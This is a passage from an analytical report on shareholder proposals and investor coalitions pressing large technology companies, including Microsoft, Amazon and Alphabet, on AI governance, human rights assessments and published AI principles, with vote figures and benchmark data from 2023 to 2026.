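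Large fund managers may also have become more reluctant to support social proposals in general. Support for a Microsoft proposal that was not mainly about AI, requesting a report on data centres in countries with poor human rights records, fell from 33.6% in 2023 to 27.5% in 2025. But support for equal voting rights at Alphabet stayed at about 31% from 2024 to 2026, so shareholders had not turned against every kind of proposal. This pattern fits a retreat from social requests better than growing trust in how companies handle AI, though vote totals do not show which investors changed their minds.

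### Microsoft's human rights votes

Microsoft holds its annual meeting in December, so its votes fall outside the Glass Lewis averages. In December 2024, shareholders rejected six proposals, three of them on the risks of AI, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business*. A year later, requests about data used in AI won 13.4% of the vote, and those about AI tools for oil and gas production won 8.8%, according to Microsoft (2025).

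A proposal on human rights due diligence, the checks a company makes to avoid contributing to abuses, did much better at the same meeting. It won 26.3% of the vote, more than any AI proposal at Alphabet, Amazon or Meta that year. The filers wanted Microsoft to report on whether these checks worked, including whether customers such as armed forces were misusing its AI and cloud services. The proposal concerned a specific controversy over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud, and was not a general request for more information about AI.

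Shareholders will vote on the proposal again on 8 December 2026. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) names a Catholic religious order as the lead filer, joined by 55 other shareholders. Together they hold more than $300 million of shares, compared with $80 million for the previous year's filers.

### Amazon's shorter ballot

Amazon's shareholders had fewer proposals to consider in 2026 because the company left seven off the ballot. In 2025 it had tried to exclude twelve. The SEC's staff agreed in five cases, the filers withdrew three proposals, and the remaining four went to a vote. In 2026 the staff did not review the exclusions, and all seven stood. Glass Lewis does not identify the subjects of the seven proposals, so they may not have concerned AI, but the same approach would work against an AI proposal.

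Several investor groups, including SOC Investment Group and Oxfam America, responded by urging shareholders to vote against four Amazon directors, among them the AI researcher Andrew Ng, at the meeting on 20 May 2026. PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* (2026) records their argument that the board's nominations and governance committee was responsible for the exclusions.

Amazon had also resisted a milder version of the AFL-CIO's request. After failing to get a board committee on AI in 2024, the federation asked in 2025 for an outside assessment of how well the existing board oversaw AI's human rights risks. The 2025 proposal would have left the board free to organise itself, but it won only 10.3% of the vote, according to PRI's *Human Rights Impact of AI Deployment at AMAZON.COM, INC*.

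### Concessions from companies

The clearest concessions came from companies that do not develop the leading AI models. Hudson (2024) reports in *Shareholders push for big tech to report on human rights risks* that the AFL-CIO withdrew its 2024 proposals at Disney and Comcast after both agreed to disclose more about their use of AI. Disney had tried to exclude the proposal as ordinary business, but the SEC's staff did not allow it. Under the 2026 season's rules, Disney could have excluded the proposal without that review and would have had less reason to bargain.

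UnitedHealth, a health insurer, made a similar promise to SHARE in March 2024. SHARE withdrew its proposal, and in May the company published a section on responsible AI in its sustainability report. The section covered how the company used AI, who oversaw it and an independent assessment of its programme. SHARE's request, the promise and the publication followed one another within months, which is good evidence that the proposal made a difference.

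The evidence that a proposal influenced the company is weaker at Alphabet. In mid-2025, Alphabet agreed to set up a board committee on risk and compliance to settle a shareholder lawsuit about competition law. That explains its Risk and Compliance Committee more directly than Trillium's proposal does, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats the committee as the one case in which a proposal influenced the company. The only support for that view is timing, since the committee appeared 16 months after the vote on the proposal. It met once in 2025.

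Investors asked Amazon for an independent review of how customers use its technology, including for surveillance. In the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *2024 Tech Proposals* (2024), the lead filer complained that the company still refused after two years of substantial support for the request.

An earlier shareholder proposal that Arjuna backed led Microsoft to commission and publish a review of its policies on sexual harassment and gender discrimination, according to GeekWire's *Nirvana's Krist Novoselic and other Microsoft shareholders press company on AI safety*. It is less clear whether shareholders influenced Microsoft's reviews of the Israeli military's use of its technology. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice, the first review failed to find the military's misuse. Microsoft began a second after journalists reported the misuse, and found that the military had stored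 mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. Employees had been raising the same risks since 2024.

Microsoft published a summary of the second review in June 2026, six months after the 26.3% vote. The vote may have encouraged it to publish, but the filers credit the press with prompting the review. They object that the summary does not explain how the investigators worked, or whether the military used the data to choose targets in Gaza.

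In September 2026, Microsoft agreed to preserve shareholders' right to file proposals through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). Its shareholders should be able to raise AI again in 2027 even if the SEC abolishes Rule 14a-8.

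## The World Benchmarking Alliance coalition and asset managers' own AI policies

Most investors who want something from a technology company ask for a private meeting instead of filing a shareholder proposal, and they are more likely to get one if other shareholders ask for the same thing. In September 2022 the World Benchmarking Alliance brought together 32 investors to seek such meetings about AI, in what is now called the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI. By November 2025 the coalition had 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion, along with 14 civil society groups, according to the Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025).

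That total overstates the coalition's power, because it covers everything the members manage, not just their shares in technology companies. Each member also decides for itself how to vote, and the Alliance gives no voting advice, according to its case study for PRI, which gave the coalition its human rights award in 2025.

### From a public benchmark to a private meeting

The Alliance supplies the data through its Digital Inclusion Benchmark, which assesses 200 large technology companies, from chip makers to telecoms operators. Its researchers work from public documents and let each company comment on a draft. The 2021 edition covered 150 companies and found that only 20 had published AI principles. The Alliance wrote to the other 130, and the investors chose 44 companies for further contact.

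Small groups of investors then engaged with individual companies. In the first phase, they asked each company how it defined AI and used it in its business, how it took ethics into account, who was responsible, and whether it planned to publish principles. The investors record their progress on a shared platform and share what they have learned on quarterly calls, and campaigners and researchers brief them on the risks. Any organisation committed to the subject may join the coalition free of charge, except companies outside finance, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *All you need to know about the Collective Impact Coalition*.

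Investors usually start with a company's investor relations staff, who can introduce them to its AI or human rights specialists but can also block access to those specialists. The World Benchmarking Alliance found that 28 of the 44 companies replied in the first year. Several that refused argued that the risks of AI were immaterial or did not apply to them. This argument was especially common among media and communications companies, some of which advertised their own chatbots or personalised recommendations.

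By the start of the second phase in February 2024, the investors thought that publishing principles was no longer enough. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *2024 Investor statement on Ethical AI* (2024) asked companies to disclose four things:

- the principles that guide how they develop, use and buy AI
- who governs and oversees AI
- how they apply the principles to particular products and services
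- how they assess the effects of AI, especially on human rights and in high-risk uses.

The investors' more detailed list of questions also covers red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Candriam, a European fund manager, merged its facial recognition campaign into the coalition.

SAP, the German software company, provides the kind of evidence the investors want. It puts every AI project through an ethics assessment and has reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years. The Alliance presents this as good practice but does not report how many projects SAP turned down, which would be a better sign of whether the reviews affect its decisions.

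### Who answered

The investors had planned to approach all 200 companies. By November 2025 they had approached 77, of which 52 had replied and 31 had agreed to a meeting. (The Alliance gives the total as 76, but its list has 77 names.) Electronics and chip companies replied most often (16 of 20), followed by telecoms operators (15 of 20) and software companies (10 of 17). Netflix and Spotify did not reply.

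A company counted as having replied even if it only sent an acknowledgement, as Alphabet and Amazon did in the second phase. The list records no reply from Apple, Meta or the chip designer Nvidia. Among the largest US cloud and platform companies, only Microsoft had a substantial conversation with the investors, sharing detailed information and giving them access to its chief responsible AI officer. Alibaba and Tencent in China were also more forthcoming than most of their American rivals.

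Founder control cannot fully explain the silence, since Amazon and Apple have no controlling founder, and size probably matters more. Companies that dealt only with the Alliance's researchers had about twice the average revenue of those that dealt only with the investors, although a few very large companies account for most of that difference. A company worth trillions of dollars risks little by disappointing 64 fund managers, most of whom own a small fraction of its shares.

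A company that ignores the coalition may still publish a lot about its approach to AI. Alphabet issues a yearly report on responsible AI, and Nvidia has a detailed policy. Referring the investors to such documents would not meet most of their request, because the investors were asking mainly for information the documents leave out, such as figures on how well the safeguards work and the results of human rights assessments.

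### Whether the investors made the difference

The Alliance's own data do not support its main claim of success, that 19 of the 44 companies in the first phase published AI principles. The number first appeared in September 2023 as the increase in companies with AI principles across the whole benchmark, from 33 to 52. Five of those 19 had just joined the benchmark, so they could not have been among the 44, which came from the earlier group of 150. Four of the five had adopted their principles in 2021, before the coalition existed.

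The World Benchmarking Alliance also listed the year each of the 52 companies adopted its own principles. Sixteen companies, not counting the newcomers, adopted theirs in 2022 or 2023, and only 11 of these are on the list of companies the investors approached. So the correct figure by September 2023 was probably no more than 11 of 44. A few more companies may have published principles before the second phase began.

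Even so, companies that heard from the investors published more often than those that did not. The table combines the World Benchmarking Alliance's lists with the nine companies that its *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* names as first-time publishers in 2025.

| Companies that started without principles | Approached by investors | Not approached |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted principles in 2022 or by September 2023 | Up to 11 of 44 (25%) | About 5 of 73 (7%) |
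| Had none in September 2023, first published in 2025 | 6 of 47 (13%) | 3 of 101 (3%) |

These are rough estimates. The investors may have contacted some of the 11 only in the second phase, and some principles from 2022 predate the coalition's launch that September. The second row also includes companies that had already published in 2024 and so could not publish for the first time in 2025. Still, in both periods the companies that the investors approached were about four times as likely to publish.

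Selection could explain much of this gap. The investors chose companies that they owned and thought worth the effort, and many of these were well-known businesses that already faced questions from customers and regulators. If the meetings changed minds, companies that replied should have published far more often than companies that did not. Among the 47 approached companies in the second row, about one in seven of those that replied published in 2025 (four companies), compared with about one in ten of those that never replied (two companies). But a letter can influence a company that doesn't answer it, and the numbers are too small to settle the matter.

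The timing also does not support the Alliance's case. Of the 52 companies with principles in September 2023, 14 had adopted them in 2021, 12 in 2022 and five in 2023. Companies had therefore started to publish principles more often a year before the coalition began. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the coalition's launch, so the effects of the two events are hard to separate, but neither led to an immediate surge in new principles.

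The largest increase came later, from 52 companies in September 2023 to 71 in September 2024. During that year the second phase began, the European Union adopted its AI Act, and companies were adding generative AI to their products. In 2025 the coalition was larger than ever, yet only nine companies published principles for the first time. Perhaps the companies that were easiest to persuade had already published theirs. The World Benchmarking Alliance also warned that looser regulation in the United States and Europe was reducing pressure on companies. If that is why publication slowed, the prospect of regulation had probably influenced companies more than the investors' letters had.

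The best evidence that the coalition had an effect is what companies told it privately. Some confirmed that the investors' interest had prompted them to publish their principles or to do so sooner. The Alliance does not name these companies, and companies have a reason to tell shareholders that they listened. But the accounts are plausible, because publishing a page of principles takes little effort. The coalition probably hastened publication by some companies that were already inclined to publish.

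### Human rights assessments

Companies have made less progress on the second phase's harder requests. The 2024 figures come from the World Benchmarking Alliance's *New data on ethical AI to ring in the Global Digital Compact* (2024).

| Companies out of 200 | September 2023 | September 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI principles | 52 | 71 | 77 |
| Principles include human rights | 31 | 38 | 41 |
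| Human rights impact assessments of AI | 6 | 16 | 0 |

The Alliance made its criteria stricter, and in 2026 it looked for proof of comprehensive assessments covering the AI that a company develops, buys and uses. The fall from 16 to zero therefore does not mean that companies stopped making assessments. Stricter criteria may also explain why the total for principles is 77 rather than 80, the sum of the earlier 71 and the nine new publishers.

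In January 2026 the World Benchmarking Alliance announced that none of the companies disclosed the results of their human rights assessments. This is not literally true, because Microsoft has published the findings and recommendations of one assessment. After shareholders raised concerns, it hired the law firm Foley Hoag to assess technology that it licenses to law enforcement agencies. The Alliance had praised that assessment a month before the announcement, and it acknowledged in January that Microsoft came close to meeting the new criteria. The assessment was detailed but covered only part of Microsoft's business, and no company has published a comprehensive assessment of its AI.

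The number of companies explaining how they put their principles into practice also rose, from eight in 2023 to 29 in 2024, and the number with an AI ethics committee or similar body rose from 19 to 41. The coalition can take little credit for these increases, because its second phase was only seven months old by then. The Alliance cautioned that some of the committees might exist only on paper.

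### The coalition in 2026

The coalition was still active in July 2026, when its members managed more than $11 trillion, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026). By September the Alliance had listed a new investor statement on its website. But the Alliance itself has shrunk. After donors cut its funding, 49 staff left during 2025 and it dissolved the seven teams that had run its benchmarks, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It also closed another of its coalitions, on violence and harassment in supply chains, ahead of schedule.

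The Alliance is replacing its separate benchmarks with a single framework for climate, nature and social issues, in which AI falls mainly under the social part. It plans to use the 2025 results as a baseline. But if the new framework has fewer questions on AI, investors will lose some of the detail that lets them show a company how it compares with its rivals.

The Alliance has also concluded that polite letters do not work on the largest companies. In December 2025 it recommended that investors go to boards directly, name the companies that do not reply, and file shareholder proposals where there is clear evidence of harm. It had already named them in its published list. Filing proposals will become harder if the SEC abolishes Rule 14a-8.

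### Asset managers' requests and their votes

The investors who lead the coalition broadly agree on what they want. In 2024, Fidelity International called for companies to move from high-level commitments to "more robust demonstration of action", and Boston Common Asset Management said it expected clear standards for governance, impact assessment and implementation (World Benchmarking Alliance, *WBA, investors and civil society call on tech companies*, 2024). Amundi, Europe's largest asset manager, joined them in leading the coalition in 2025.

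Storebrand, a Norwegian member of the coalition, prefers to work with other investors because the issues are complex and the companies are so large that one investor has little chance of influencing them, according to Storebrand Asset Management's *A human-centred architecture for AI* (2024). Storebrand wants companies to show how they apply their principles, and it is most concerned that so few assess the effects of AI on human rights. It accepts that companies lack clear guidelines for these assessments and wants someone to write them. Besides engaging in dialogue, Storebrand has excluded PDD, the Chinese owner of the shopping platform Temu, from its investments because of the risk of human rights violations. PDD never replied to the coalition.

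It is harder to tell whether members vote in line with these policies, because neither of the coalition's progress reports records their votes on AI proposals. A few members, including Mercy Investment Services, SHARE and EdenTree, made their position public by leading or backing AI proposals at Meta or Alphabet in 2024. Membership alone does not show how the others vote, since a fund manager could ask Amazon for a meeting on AI governance and then vote with Amazon's board a month later.

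Fund managers can have good reasons to oppose shareholder proposals for new reports. Directors have access to confidential test results and legal advice that shareholders cannot see. A fund manager with hundreds of holdings may doubt that it knows better than the board which report a company should write, or may learn more from a private meeting than from a published document. Alphinity, which had interviewed Microsoft staff, reasoned this way when it opposed the misinformation proposal at the company.

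Nintendo is another example of why an investor might defer to managers. It has no separate AI policy, so it does badly on the coalition's first request. Yet it has avoided adding new generative AI tools to its game design, partly out of concern for privacy and intellectual property, and it discussed this openly with the investors. An investor who judged the company by its published documents would have missed its caution.

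But deferring to a board makes sense only if investors can check what it is doing. Microsoft and Nintendo made that possible by talking to investors. Meta and Apple did not talk to them, and Alphabet and Amazon barely did, so an investor who trusts these four boards has to rely on their public statements. The case for supporting a proposal is therefore strongest at the companies that refuse to meet.

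Asset managers also have a financial interest in the companies they question. Ellmen (2026) writes in *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* that funds with ESG guidelines have built up large technology holdings since the early 2000s because the sector earned good returns and seemed to pollute little. These funds have profited from the AI boom, and their clients may now object to it. In polling for the climate news site Heatmap, the share of Americans who would oppose a data centre in their community rose from 42% in August 2025 to 75% a year later.

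Some investors have responded by choosing which developer to invest in. In 2024 the Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation together bought 250,000 shares in Anthropic for $7.5 million because they thought its mission matched their own. Ellmen reports that the shares have since risen about fiftyfold. A stake of that size gives the investors little influence over the company, and such a large gain makes it harder for them to criticize it.

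### What savers want

Fund managers vote on behalf of savers, whose views on AI may differ from theirs. In April 2024 PensionBee, a British online pension provider, surveyed 378 of its customers, and 72% thought shareholders should use their votes to influence how technology companies use AI. It also surveyed 1,000 UK residents with pensions. FF News' *Shareholders Of Tech Giants Fail To Address Pension Savers’ Concerns Surrounding AI* compares savers' views on particular proposals with the votes that followed, though it is unclear which survey these views come from.

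| Proposal in 2024 | Savers in favour | Shareholder vote |
|---|---|---|
| Report on AI-generated misinformation, Meta | 68% | 17% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation, Alphabet | 68% | 18% |
| Board committee on AI, Amazon | 45% | About 10% |

The gap is too large to dismiss, but the two columns measure different things. A saver who likes the idea of a report has not read the board's reply or considered the cost. The survey also counts each saver once, whereas the founders dominate the votes at Meta and Alphabet. Excluding founder-controlled shares, support at Meta was about 54%, much closer to the level among savers. At Amazon, where no founder controls the vote, fund managers and other shareholders were far less keen on a new committee than savers were, though it lacked majority support even among savers.
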